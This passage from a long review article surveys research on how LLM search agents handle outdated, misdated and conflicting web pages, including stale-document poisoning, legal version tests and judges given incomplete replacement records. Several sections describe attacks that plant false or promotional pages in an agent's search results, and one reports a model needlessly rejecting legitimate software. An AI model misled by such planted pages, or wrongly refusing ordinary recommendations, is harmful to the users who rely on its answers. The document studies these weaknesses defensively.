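| Pages collected | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages with any information from after the cutoff | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page scoring 3 or 4 | 71.0% | 81.2% |
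| Questions with at least one page scoring 4 | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Two people also scored 134 of the pages. The model's scores matched theirs exactly on 76.1% of these pages when 0 and 1 counted as the same score, and most mismatches were between neighbouring scores. The percentages are therefore approximate, but the model's scoring errors are unlikely to explain so many failures. An agent that reads three pages per question would run into the problem less often than one that reads a hundred.

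El Lahib and colleagues describe four ways in which later information got through:

- **Updated pages.** For a question from November 2021 about North Korean missile tests, Google returned a list of launches that first appeared in 2017. Its editors had kept adding launches through 2023.
- **Related content.** For the same question, Google returned an article from 2016 that contained nothing new. But a box of related articles mentioned a launch in December 2023, which gave away the answer.
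- **Missing events.** For a question from 2021 about a war between the United States and Iran by 2024, a CNN timeline ran from 1951 to 2025 and listed no such war. A reader could infer that none had happened.
- **Wrong dates.** A page with a "last updated" date in 2020 stated that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A program that double-checked the results by reading the date on each page would have let this one through.

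The filters did worse for older cutoffs. About 46% of Google's pages contained later information when the cutoff was in 2021 or 2022, compared with 26.6% for 2025. This makes sense because editors had more time to change the older pages.

To measure the effect on forecasts, the researchers used the Brier score. The forecaster gives each event a probability p, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For N events,

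Brier score = [(p₁ − y₁)² + … + (p_N − y_N)²] / N

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. El Lahib and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b different sets of Google's pages for 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025:

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
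| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| No information from after the cutoff | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Scores of 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Score of 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 |

The model did hardly better than chance when its evidence contained no leaks, but it looked like a good forecaster when given a handful of pages that leaked the answer. This gap is probably larger than it would be in ordinary use, because the researchers chose only questions for which at least one page revealed the answer. They also gave the model only the leaked pages, while a real search would mix them with dozens of others.

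The same fault would affect agents that don't do forecasting. If a tenant in a dispute over an old lease asks what the deposit limit was in 2021, a search for pages from before 2022 may return the ministry's page with this year's figure.

### Old pages chosen with later knowledge

A date filter can distort the evidence even when every page really is old. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. A search for "October 7" before 2022 brought up articles about conflict in the Middle East, although Hamas did not attack Israel on that date until 2023. A search for "June 18" with the same limit did not bring up the Battle of Waterloo, which was fought on that day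 in 1815.

The likely reason is that today's search engine ranks old pages by what people find important today. The first five results from early 2022 for "Yamal" included a fan forum's discussion of Lamine Yamal, then a 14-year-old footballer. Paleka and colleagues present these as suggestive examples and didn't measure how common the effect is. But an agent researching what people were worried about in 2018 should be careful about treating the top results as typical of that year.

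They also found plain errors. A search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, limited to January to September 2024, returned a page dated 14 January 2024 that mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee didn't announce until October.

### A date stamp as testimony

The date in a search result may not show when the page was written or last changed. According to *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), search engines give each address one estimated date, based on some mixture of when the page appeared, when the engine first indexed it and what dates it contains. One date can't describe a page such as Yahoo Finance's table of past share prices, which keeps the same address while new rows appear every trading day. The date is still useful evidence, and it is often right for ordinary news articles. If the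 answer depends on the date, the agent should look for further evidence that the site doesn't control, such as an archived capture of the page.

The closest tests of whether models can work out when a web page was written come from forecasting research, where a model reads each page and removes those containing information from after a cutoff date. This is easier than dating the page itself. The researchers also told the models to look for dates, so the tests don't show whether an agent would check without being asked.

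Models are good at catching information from after a cutoff date but often reject acceptable pages too. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash removed 320 of the 341 search results that a second model judged too late, along with 29.9% of the acceptable ones. It rejected a page about the usual weather in Dijon because the page mentioned June 2025, as if it reported that month's weather. The second model also made mistakes, such as objecting to a report on Ethiopia because of the date in a link's title, although the report itself contained nothing from after the cutoff.

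Chai and colleagues tested their filters on labelled samples of 150 page visits and 150 search outputs. GPT-5.2, which read the full pages, caught all 41 visits that it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 14 of the other 109. Kimi K2.5, which read only titles and snippets, caught 24 of the 26 search outputs that it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4 of the other 124. Both models had the question and its answer, an advantage that let them block a page for revealing the answer without working out its date.

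Wang and colleagues removed this advantage by hiding the question and the answer from the reviewing model, which could search the web when a page's timing was unclear. The model withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages. When the researchers repeated 3,087 of the reviews with more reasoning effort, 95.7% of the decisions stayed the same. The model was consistent, but it could have made the same mistakes both times.

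One result that Kimi K2.5 missed had a publication date of 17 April 2019, but its snippet listed the top films at the box office for 13–15 March 2026.

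## Whether an older source still applies

An agent has to check a document's applicability, meaning whether its statements still hold at the date the question is about. A correct date doesn't establish this, because it shows only how old the page is. A deposit law from 1974 is still in force if parliament never replaced it, and guidance issued last month no longer counts if the ministry has withdrawn it.

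Suppose the two-month deposit limit took effect on 1 July 2019, the one-month limit takes effect next 1 January, and each covers leases signed from that day on. The pages that the tenant's agent found are then right about different leases:

| Lease signed | Limit | Page that gives it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Three months' rent | The blog post from 2017 |
| Today, 5 December | Two months' rent | The ministry's undated page |
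| Next January | One month's rent | Last month's news report |

The newest page gives the wrong limit for a lease signed today, and only the oldest page gives the right limit for a dispute over the 2018 lease.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, write applicability as a function. If I is the period in which a document is valid and t is the date the question is about, then

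g(t) = 1 if t falls within I, and 0 otherwise

For the ministry's page, g is 1 today and 0 in January. The formula doesn't include the date the page was written. That date is only a clue, because an older page has had more time to go out of date.

### The argument for believing the newer source

An agent that finds two conflicting pages could simply believe the newer one. The reasoning behind this rule has four premises:

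1. Both pages answer the question for the date the user means.
2. The newer page contains newer information.
3. Any change it reports has taken effect.
4. The newer document replaces the older one.

If all four are true and the newer page is accurate, the agent should believe it. But each of them can be false.

An older source may be the right one if the user is asking about the past. According to *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026), France's standard corporate tax rate was 33⅓% in 2018 and has been 25% since 2022. A company checking its 2018 tax bill needs the law as it stood that year, because today's official text would give the wrong rate.

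A new page may repeat an old fact, for example if a blogger pastes in an outdated answer from an AI assistant. Search Engine World's *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones*, a trade-site test of 15 AI assistants in July 2026, quotes an answer from Mistral's assistant that gives the 2026 price of Germany's monthly public transport ticket as €49. That was the 2024 price, and the ticket now costs €63.

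A page may also describe a change that hasn't happened. Search Engine World gives the example of a recommendation to raise the German broadcasting fee from €18.36 to €18.94 a month. The press discussed it widely, but it never became law, so an older page that lists €18.36 is still right. Other changes are certain but still in the future. The French tax code already contains provisions that take effect as late as 2031.

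Finally, a later document may add to an earlier one and leave it in force. The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes technical standards as numbered documents called RFCs (Requests for Comments), and their index distinguishes an RFC that replaces another from one that only updates it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) mentions RFC 8210, which introduces a new version of a protocol for internet routers. RFC 8210 updates RFC 6810, which the index still lists as in force.

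The rule works best for questions that can have only one current answer, such as who is mayor of Paris. Even then, the agent needs to know that the newer page isn't a copy of old text.

### Questions about an earlier date

Cymbler and colleagues tested how well agents answer questions about an earlier year when they have only the current law. They wrote 209 questions about French tax law and gave them to 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. An answer counted as correct only if it gave both the right article and the right figure.

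The models got 3.0% right from memory and 2.7% right with the current text of the correct article. These low scores were largely built into the test, because the researchers had kept only questions that no model could answer from memory, and for 208 of the 209, the current text didn't contain the right figure. The more informative result is the 98.3% they got right when a program found the article and supplied the version in force on the date in the question. The models could read old law, but the program had chosen the version for them. One article of the code has had 94 versions, often with nearly identical wording, so an ordinary search by similarity of meaning would be poor at distinguishing them.

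A search of the open web is less reliable than such a program. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested models on German law with questions that mention a date but don't point out that the law has since changed. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample from a driver on 3 March 2017 without asking a judge, although one is available. The order was unlawful then, but would have been lawful after a change that took effect on 24 August 2017.

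The researchers had 113 questions of this kind, each about a single provision. They compared the models' memory, web search, and two systems that first removed every version of the law not in force on the date in question. The table shows how often a model's conclusion got full marks:

| Model | Memory only | Web search | Versions filtered by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |
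| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 40% | 44–50% |

Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a model could get about half of those right by guessing. Claude's score from memory is low partly because it declined to answer 25 questions, which the prompt allowed.

With web search, the models scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, on questions about events after October 2014 than on questions about earlier events. The gap was not significant for the other methods. Prior and colleagues suggest that search engines favour current versions of a law. Old versions may also be harder to find online.

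The same study included 115 questions to which the newer law applied. Since 1 January 2025, for example, a German tenant can object to a landlord's notice of termination by email, whereas the law previously required a signed letter. GPT-5.1 got full marks for choosing the right version of the law on 17% of these questions with web search, compared with 73–75% with the filtered texts. Web search therefore didn't reliably lead the models to either the old law or the new one.

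### An outdated passage beside the current one

An agent often finds an outdated fact alongside the current one. *HOH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on such pairs, found by comparing monthly copies of Wikipedia from 2024. When a basketball player changed teams, for instance, the old and new sentences became two passages for the same question. The models saw the current date and the date each passage was last modified, and the prompt instructed them to prioritize the latest information.

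The score was the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with admissions of ignorance counting as zero. The researchers gave each model the current passage with a second one that was either outdated or merely on a similar subject:

| Model | Current passage and a similar one | Current passage and an outdated one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.1 | 73.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.7 | 50.9 |
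| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.3 | 33.9 |

The models had all the information they needed in both cases, so one outdated passage did far more harm than one irrelevant one.

The order of the passages also affected the scores. Putting the newest first raised Llama 70B's score to 83.9, and putting it last lowered the score to 61.0. Qwen scored higher with the newest last (61.5) than with the newest first (7.8), as if it relied on the last passage it was given. A developer who sorts pages by date therefore needs to test which order suits the model.

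These are small or older models, and the outdated passages came from earlier versions of the same articles. Outdated web pages differ more in wording, which could make a conflict easier or harder to notice.

### Stale-document poisoning

In these comparisons, Ouyang and colleagues supplied the right answer alongside the outdated one. Ahmed and colleagues examined a worse case, in which a model that can answer correctly on its own receives only an outdated document. If the document makes the model's answer wrong, they call this stale-document poisoning. The document is genuine and was once correct, unlike the false pages that attackers plant for retrieval systems.

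The researchers collected 317 "knowledge reversals", cases in which an official source once supported one answer and now supports another. Of these, 87 are in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in online platform policies. For example, doctors used to give beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack even when the heart still pumped well, and US courts deferred to federal agencies under the *Chevron* doctrine until the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024.

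For each model m, they first found the set E of questions that it answered correctly without any document. They then added the outdated document and calculated the poisoning rate:

P(m) = questions in E that m no longer answers correctly / all questions in E

The poisoning rate includes only questions the model answered correctly on its own, so it isolates the harm done by the document. Qwen2.5-7B answered 51 of the medical questions correctly on its own. When given the strongest instruction to trust the document, it answered 39 of those incorrectly, a poisoning rate of 76%.

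The wording of the prompt made a large difference. The researchers varied whether the document's heading called it "most current" and whether the prompt told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge. These are the poisoning rates on the medical questions:

| Heading | Told to follow the document | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year only | No | 37% | 30% |
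| "Most current" and year | No | 61% | 34% |
| Year only | Yes | 75% | 66% |
| "Most current" and year | Yes | 76% | 66% |

The rates of 37% and 30% are the strongest evidence of a fault in the models, because those prompts contained no instruction to trust the document. In the other rows, the prompt includes either a reason to believe the outdated claim or an instruction to follow it. A model that follows such an instruction is doing what the user asked, even though the result is wrong.

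The researchers used the strongest prompt to compare subjects and model sizes:

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

The larger models were no safer overall and did worse in medicine. When given an up-to-date medical document with the same prompt, the models kept all their correct answers and corrected 97% to 100% of their earlier mistakes. They followed current and outdated evidence alike, which helps only if the search returns current evidence.

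GPT-5.5 did no better in medicine, where it answered 83 of 87 questions correctly on its own and an outdated document overturned 74 of those answers (89%). The rates were much lower in law (12 of 46), software (2 of 18) and platform policy (2 of 15). Ahmed and colleagues don't state which prompt GPT-5.5 received, so its results aren't comparable with the 30% and 37% for the smaller models. They report them directly after the results for the strongest prompt, so GPT-5.5 may have been ordered to follow the document.

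The documents in these tests were also much shorter than web pages. Each consisted of a heading with a year and a recommended action. A real page might carry a notice that the guidance has expired, or cite a law that the model knows to be obsolete. But an agent that reads a short summary instead of the full page may receive something very close to the test document.

### When only the date changes

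A model could resist outdated documents by distrusting all documents, so a good test also needs cases in which the same document is right. Ahmed and colleagues found 50 reversals with a clear date on which the old advice stopped applying. They showed the models the same evidence and question twice, once with a date before then and once with a date after, and asked them to choose between the old and new answers.

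They measured the applicability gap:

G = share of old answers while the evidence is valid − share of old answers after it has expired

A model scores 1 if it always switches at the right time, and 0 if it always follows the document or always ignores it.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
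| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The two large models switched correctly on 6 and 7 of the 50 items when given only the dates, and on nearly all of them once the prompt stated when the evidence stopped applying.

If a guideline is from 2015 and a question is about 2024, those dates don't show whether the guideline expired in between, so the model has to rely on its training to detect a reversal. When the prompt gives the end date, the model only has to compare two dates. An agent should therefore check whether and when a document stopped being valid, for example by searching for a repeal, a withdrawal notice or a later edition. A large model can then apply what the search finds.

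Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether the date caused the switch. They ran each prompt with a valid date and with an expired date, then copied the model's internal values for the valid date into the expired-date run. This moved the preference towards the old answer by 23.08 logits in Qwen2.5-72B and 7.82 in Llama-3.1-70B. (Logits are the raw scores from which a model calculates probabilities.) Copying the values around the document's own date, which was the same in both runs, moved the preference by at most 0.04 logits. The parts of the network involved also helped with ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers, so they don't seem to be a special mechanism for judging old evidence. The test used only items on which the model already preferred the right answer for each date.

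Recognising that a document is outdated may not be enough either. In a separate test, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical claims "superseded". Yet when the prompt told it to follow the document, it failed on 35 of the 53 questions it had answered correctly without one. But its labels weren't very informative, because it also labelled 39 of the 87 current claims "superseded".

### Ranking pages by date

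Another remedy is to keep outdated pages from reaching the model. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker, a program that reorders search results before the model reads them. It took the four documents closest in meaning to the question and scored each one:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × replacement wording

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. The last term is 1 if the document contains explicit wording about one thing replacing another, and 0 otherwise.

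Each question had one current and two outdated documents. When their dates were correct, the re-ranker reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in medicine and law, but the poisoning rate remained between 53% and 61%. Without dates, three of the four rates fell by 1.0 to 4.0 points and one rose slightly. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document. This is a serious weakness on the web, where page dates are often unreliable.

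The formula can also rank old documents too low when they still apply. Suppose a collection runs from 1974 to 2026 and contains the deposit law of 1974, which is still in force and has a similarity of 0.9. The law's score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0 = 0.45. A 2026 blog post about the law, with a similarity of only 0.5, scores 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 and ranks above it.

Ouyang and colleagues found a similar drawback when they made their search engine favour recent pages. The share of questions with an outdated page in the top five results fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with a page containing the right answer also fell, from 87% to 70%. Some models favour recent pages even without this adjustment. Prior and colleagues cite an experiment by Fang and colleagues in which language models ranked passages higher when the researchers gave the passages newer dates without changing the text.

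The French and German legal tests show that filtering by period of validity avoids this problem, because it keeps a law from 1974 for as long as the law is in force. But it needs a database that records when each version of a law took effect and ended. Such databases exist for French and German law, but few web pages have similar records.

### When the record of replacements has gaps

Some publishers list which documents have replaced which. An agent can look up a document there, but the list may be incomplete. Shah and colleagues tested how language models handle such gaps when they act as judges of another model's answers.

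The researchers took 48 cases from the RFC index in which one RFC replaced another. For each, they wrote one wrong answer and three right ones. One case concerns RFC 6312, published in July 2011, and RFC 6342, which replaced it the next month. Both are titled "Mobile Networks Considerations for IPv6 Deployment". The question is which document specifies that subject as of a given date.

| Answer | Document cited | Date in the question | Correct? |
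|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | RFC 6312 | 1 October 2026 | No |
| Control | RFC 6342 | 1 October 2026 | Yes |
| Date control | RFC 6312 | Before RFC 6342 existed | Yes |
| Decoy | An older RFC from another pair, which a newer one updated but didn't replace | After the update | Yes |

The date control identifies judges that reject every old document. In a pilot test, Qwen2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 faults, but it also rejected 43 of the 48 date controls. The decoy identifies judges that reject a document whenever a newer one on the same subject exists.

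The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but the researchers had removed any sentence that mentioned the replacement from the abstracts. The abstracts of RFC 6312 and RFC 6342 are identical. A careful judge could infer that two documents with the same title and abstract, published a month apart, are probably an original and its replacement, so the answer that cites RFC 6312 in 2026 is probably out of date.

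The researchers then added a line from a record of replacements. With a correct record, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults, but a simple program that looked up the record would have caught them all. To see what the judges could add to such a lookup, the researchers deleted half of the 48 replacements from the record. The record now listed RFC 6312 as in force on 1 October 2026, which contradicted what a judge could infer from the two texts.

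The next table shows how many of the 24 affected faults each judge caught. A catch counted only if the judge gave the replacement as its reason.

| Judge | Texts alone | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled an unverified note | Record with a warning about gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
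| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. The judges raised no objection to most of the faults they missed, including all 23 that Gemini missed. The results were similar when the researchers deleted a different half of the replacements, although the two halves shared 12 cases. Gemini fell from 22 catches to 4, GPT-5.5 from 24 to 10, Claude from 19 to 12 and Gemma from 17 to 0.

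A judge could understandably believe a record that wrongly lists a document as in force. But the judges still missed most of the faults when given the line "no replacement recorded", which is true and leaves open whether a replacement exists. They seem to have treated a missing entry as evidence that nothing had changed.

Warning the judges about the gaps helped three of them greatly, but it had a cost. A correct entry for a decoy shows that the older document is still in force, and the judges now gave such entries less weight too. These are the false alarms on the 48 decoys, where a judge wrongly objected that the cited document was no longer valid:

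| Judge | Texts alone | Record: "in force" | Record labelled an unverified note | Record with a warning about gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the warning, Gemini and GPT-5.5 had about as many catches and false alarms as when they saw only the texts. They apparently went from trusting the record to ignoring it, when they should have weighed it against the texts in each case. Some of the false alarms are debatable, though. For example, all four judges objected to citing RFC 6810, and a reader might well prefer RFC 8210, which describes the newer version of the protocol.

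The judges may also have relied more on resemblance than on evidence of replacement. When they had only the texts, every decoy they rejected had nearly the same title as its update. They caught most replacements that kept the old title, but when the title had changed, Claude caught only 7 of 15 and Gemma 2 of 15. They could therefore miss the change if a housing ministry replaced its "Deposit guidance" with a "Tenant's handbook".

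In a later trial, the researchers let the judges report that the record conflicted with the texts. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 faults, so it may have been able to detect a conflict in many of the cases it had passed without comment. GPT-5.5 reported a conflict twice, Gemma three times and Claude never. Developers could therefore explicitly ask agents to report such conflicts, but shouldn't expect every model to do so.

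### Changes that the user does not mention

In all these tests, the models received the relevant documents or at least a question about the fact at issue. An agent on the web has to find the change on its own, and it may have no cue to look for it.

In the test mentioned above, Search Engine World asked 15 assistants directly about recent changes. Each assistant got 50 questions in both German and English, and 242 of the 1,500 answers (16%) were outdated or wrong. Six of the 50 questions were about facts that hadn't changed, and the assistants made no mistakes on those. Without them, the error rate was about 18% (242 of 1,320 answers). Claude made no errors and Microsoft's Copilot made 52.

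These figures call for caution because one author chose the questions, scored the answers and used the results to give marketing advice. According to the article, assistants that visibly searched for every question did well, but Copilot, the worst of the 15, also visibly ran searches. No assistant invented a change, which is encouraging, but that result is based on only six facts, including the German broadcasting fee.

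Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026), in *BlindToChange*, ran a more careful test of eight models from 2026. They used deaths and departures from office between February and June 2026, after the models' training data ended. For each event they wrote a direct question and an indirect request that depended on the event without mentioning it. For example, the computer scientist Tony Hoare died on 5 March 2026. The direct question is whether Hoare is alive. The indirect request is for veteran British computer scientists who could write a new foreword for a book, and an answer is wrong if it recommends Hoare.

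Six of the models came with their own search tools. With those tools and a high reasoning setting, they gave the following shares of correct answers:

| Model | Deaths: direct | Deaths: indirect | Offices: direct | Offices: indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 92.0% | 98.5% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 87.5% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100% | 72.5% | 99.0% | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% | 69.0% | 96.0% | 85.7% |
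| GLM-5.1 | 98.5% | 64.5% | 91.0% | 74.5% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 86.0% | 34.5% | 89.6% | 72.2% |

The indirect scores would probably be higher for ordinary requests, because the researchers kept a request only if the model, without search, recommended the person in all three attempts. Relying on memory would therefore mislead the model on every request in the test.

The models made these errors mainly because they didn't check. Phukan and colleagues also gave all eight models the same search tool and told them to search before answering questions that might be time-sensitive. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the model had run no search that could have revealed the death in at least 75% of the errors about deaths. At the low reasoning setting, Claude Opus 4.7 didn't search at all for 68% of these requests. When it searched at least twice, it got 79% right, close to the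 other models.

More reasoning helped mostly because it led the models to search. With the shared tool, GPT-5.4's score on the indirect requests about deaths rose from 35.5% to 94.5%. Kimi K2.6 stayed at 78.5% because it had already been searching at the low reasoning setting.

Verifying everything would take an agent a lot of work, because a simple recommendation depends on many unstated facts and each replacement candidate needs checking too. Phukan and colleagues suggest that agents consider how likely a fact is to have changed and how much the answer depends on it. If the tenant asks only for a letter demanding the return of an excessive deposit, the agent should still look up the limit that applied when the tenant signed the lease, because the demand depends on that figure.

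## Reaching a judgement when sources disagree

An agent may check the origin, independence and dates of the pages it retrieves and still find that two contradict each other. It can then explain the conflict away, prefer one source for stated reasons, report the dispute, search further, or decline to answer.

### When each outcome is right

The agent should first look for an explanation under which all the pages are right. One question that Cattan and colleagues collected is whether public transport is faster than driving in cities. One page points out that bus lanes can make the bus faster, and another cites a study that found driving twice as fast in the United States. These can both be true, because the answer depends on the city. But the agent needs evidence for its explanation, such as the places named on the pages. Language models can easily produce a plausible explanation for why two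 figures differ, and if it is wrong, the agent will overlook a real error.

If nothing explains the disagreement, the agent may still have a good reason to prefer one source. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the footballer Paul Pogba. Mehr News Agency reported that he had quit the French national team over comments by President Macron. The BBC reported that Pogba called such stories "total fake" and would take legal action. Ge and colleagues favour the BBC because it is more reputable. A better reason is that the BBC quotes Pogba, who would know, while Mehr's article says only that the comments had "reportedly" persuaded him. The agent should give its reason in the answer so that the user can disagree with it.

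In a real dispute, where neither side has much better evidence, the agent should report who holds each position and on what grounds.

Searching further makes sense when a particular record could settle the disagreement and the agent has a realistic chance of finding it. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, a University of Waterloo thesis, tested six models on health questions and found that a single helpful document among misleading ones substantially improved their answers.

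If the search fails and a wrong answer would do more harm than no answer, the agent should decline to answer and name the record it couldn't find. But *LongSearchEval* (2026), a test of web search agents, gives no separate credit for reporting an unresolved conflict, because its scoring rules have no category for one.

### Whether to report both sides every time

A simpler policy would be to report every conflict and let the user decide. If an agent picks the wrong source and reports only that answer, the user has no way to notice the mistake. Reading an extra sentence about the other source is a small burden by comparison.

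The usual objection to presenting both positions is that it creates false balance, because readers who see two positions side by side tend to assume that both have similar support. Yuan, Kong and colleagues (2026) warn in *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* that someone could use a model's ability to sort viewpoints to simulate a balanced debate where scientists have reached a consensus. The practice would also be easy to exploit, since anyone could make a settled fact look disputed by publishing a false page.

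The dataset by Cattan and colleagues gives some idea of how often a two-sided answer is appropriate. Pages seemed to conflict for 297 of its queries, but experts found a genuine clash of opinions or research results for only 115 (39%). For another 115, the pages were compatible, and for the remaining 67, some pages were outdated or wrong. These shares are only a rough guide because the dataset favours queries with conflicts.

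False balance is mostly a problem of wording. "Some sources give two months and others give three" is misleading if the first figure comes from the law and the second from an old blog post. An agent can report the conflict without treating the two sides as equals by writing, "The law sets a limit of two months; some older pages still give three, which was the limit until 2019."

An agent has to decide which conflicts to mention, because thirty web pages will contain plenty of trivial mistakes. It should mention a rejected page if the user is likely to come across it, if the agent's reason for rejecting it is weak, or if the page being right would change what the user does.

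### One false article at the top of the results

An agent can't choose between these outcomes if it never notices the conflict. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested whether agents would look for other evidence when the first search result was false.

The researchers used GPT-5 to invent four worlds, each with its own companies, laws and events, and to write 15,476 articles about them for 77 fictional websites. About 43% of the websites were unreliable by design. The models couldn't know these worlds from training, but some answers might still have been easy to guess, so the researchers removed every question that GPT-5 answered correctly without searching in at least two of four attempts. This left 587 questions.

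Each agent could run searches and open articles for up to 100 rounds. Each search returned ten results, each with a title, snippet and site name. The agent then gave an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100%. In the adversarial condition, the researchers put one detailed false article at the top of the results for the agent's first search. They changed nothing else, so the agent could still find all the true articles. They ran each question ten times per condition, which gave 5,870 answers for each model in each condition.

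| Model | Correct with normal results | Correct with the false article first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The agents searched only slightly more when the false article was in the results. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls per question with normal results and 6.61 with the false article. The models also remained highly confident in their wrong answers.

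One question was about an invented law's maximum fine for using an unlicensed AI agent in financial markets. At least four articles gave the correct figure of $2.5 million, and the false article gave $8.7 million. GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence.

GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles on this question, including true ones, and still gave the false figure. This may be because the false article claims that the $2.5 million figure applied only to an earlier draft of the law. That claim gives an agent that reads both figures an explanation of the conflict, but it comes from one of the conflicting sources. The article's main support is an unpublished review that no other article mentions. A careful reader would have looked for the draft or the final text of the law before accepting the explanation.

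More searching doesn't guarantee a better answer. GPT-5 made 162 tool calls to build a timeline of new regulations and still got the order wrong.

Shah and Ozgur also tested people, who used the same search tool and answered 98% of the questions correctly with normal results and 93% with the false article. The questions were therefore answerable, but these scores are a weak basis for comparing people with models. The sample was 50 questions from one of the four worlds. A score of exactly 93% is impossible on 50 questions answered once, so it is unclear how many answers the figure represents. Each question apparently went to the same person in both conditions, so some people may have remembered the true answer from the earlier round.

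The people also got a stronger warning than the agents. The researchers told them that the world was invented, that they should treat every source as potentially unreliable, and that some articles might be "plausible but false". The agents' milder prompt told them to be sceptical and to compare several sources "when possible". A general warning therefore wasn't enough for these models, but the experiment doesn't show how they would do with a prompt that required them to confirm each answer.

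All six models came from OpenAI and were more than a year old by December 2026. The two smallest scored close to zero even with normal results, so only the other four provide useful evidence about the false article.

The researchers tested the false article only as the top result. They hypothesize that the models rely too much on whichever result comes first. To test this, they would have to move the same article lower, for example to fifth place, and see whether accuracy recovered. Without that comparison, the fall in accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2% could be due to the article's rank, its persuasive text, or both.

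### Differences between models

In tests of more recent models, some resisted misleading pages much better than others. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They placed misleading pages among real search results and counted how often a model recommended what those pages promoted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, and GPT-5.4 mini did in 0.8% of cases. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate, at 31.4%. Larger models weren't necessarily safer, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rate of 21.2% and the small GPT-5.4 nano had 6.4%.

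The position of the misleading pages in the search results made no significant difference to Gemini 3 Flash, the only model tested for this. That doesn't rule out an effect of rank in the Synthetic Web experiment, because the search tool in the Gemini test usually returned the text of the pages along with the results, so the model could read them all. Rank may matter more when an agent sees only snippets and has to choose which page to open.

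A model can also resist misleading pages by being suspicious of everything. In a smaller test, the researchers asked models to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant program. Even with no misleading pages in the results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons in 8 of 10 cases. GPT-5.4 mini gave a sensible answer in all 10, but it recommended a made-up add-on in all 10 when the results included misleading pages. Claude's errors may have been specific to OpenClaw, because it made none on 11 questions about other software.

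Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026), in *DeepStress*, counted wrong answers separately from cases where the agent gave no answer. They intercepted each search and had a language model write a single page in reply, with a set probability that the page was true. They tested 12 systems on 400 questions, with a limit of 100 searches per question. These are some of the results when about half of the pages were false:

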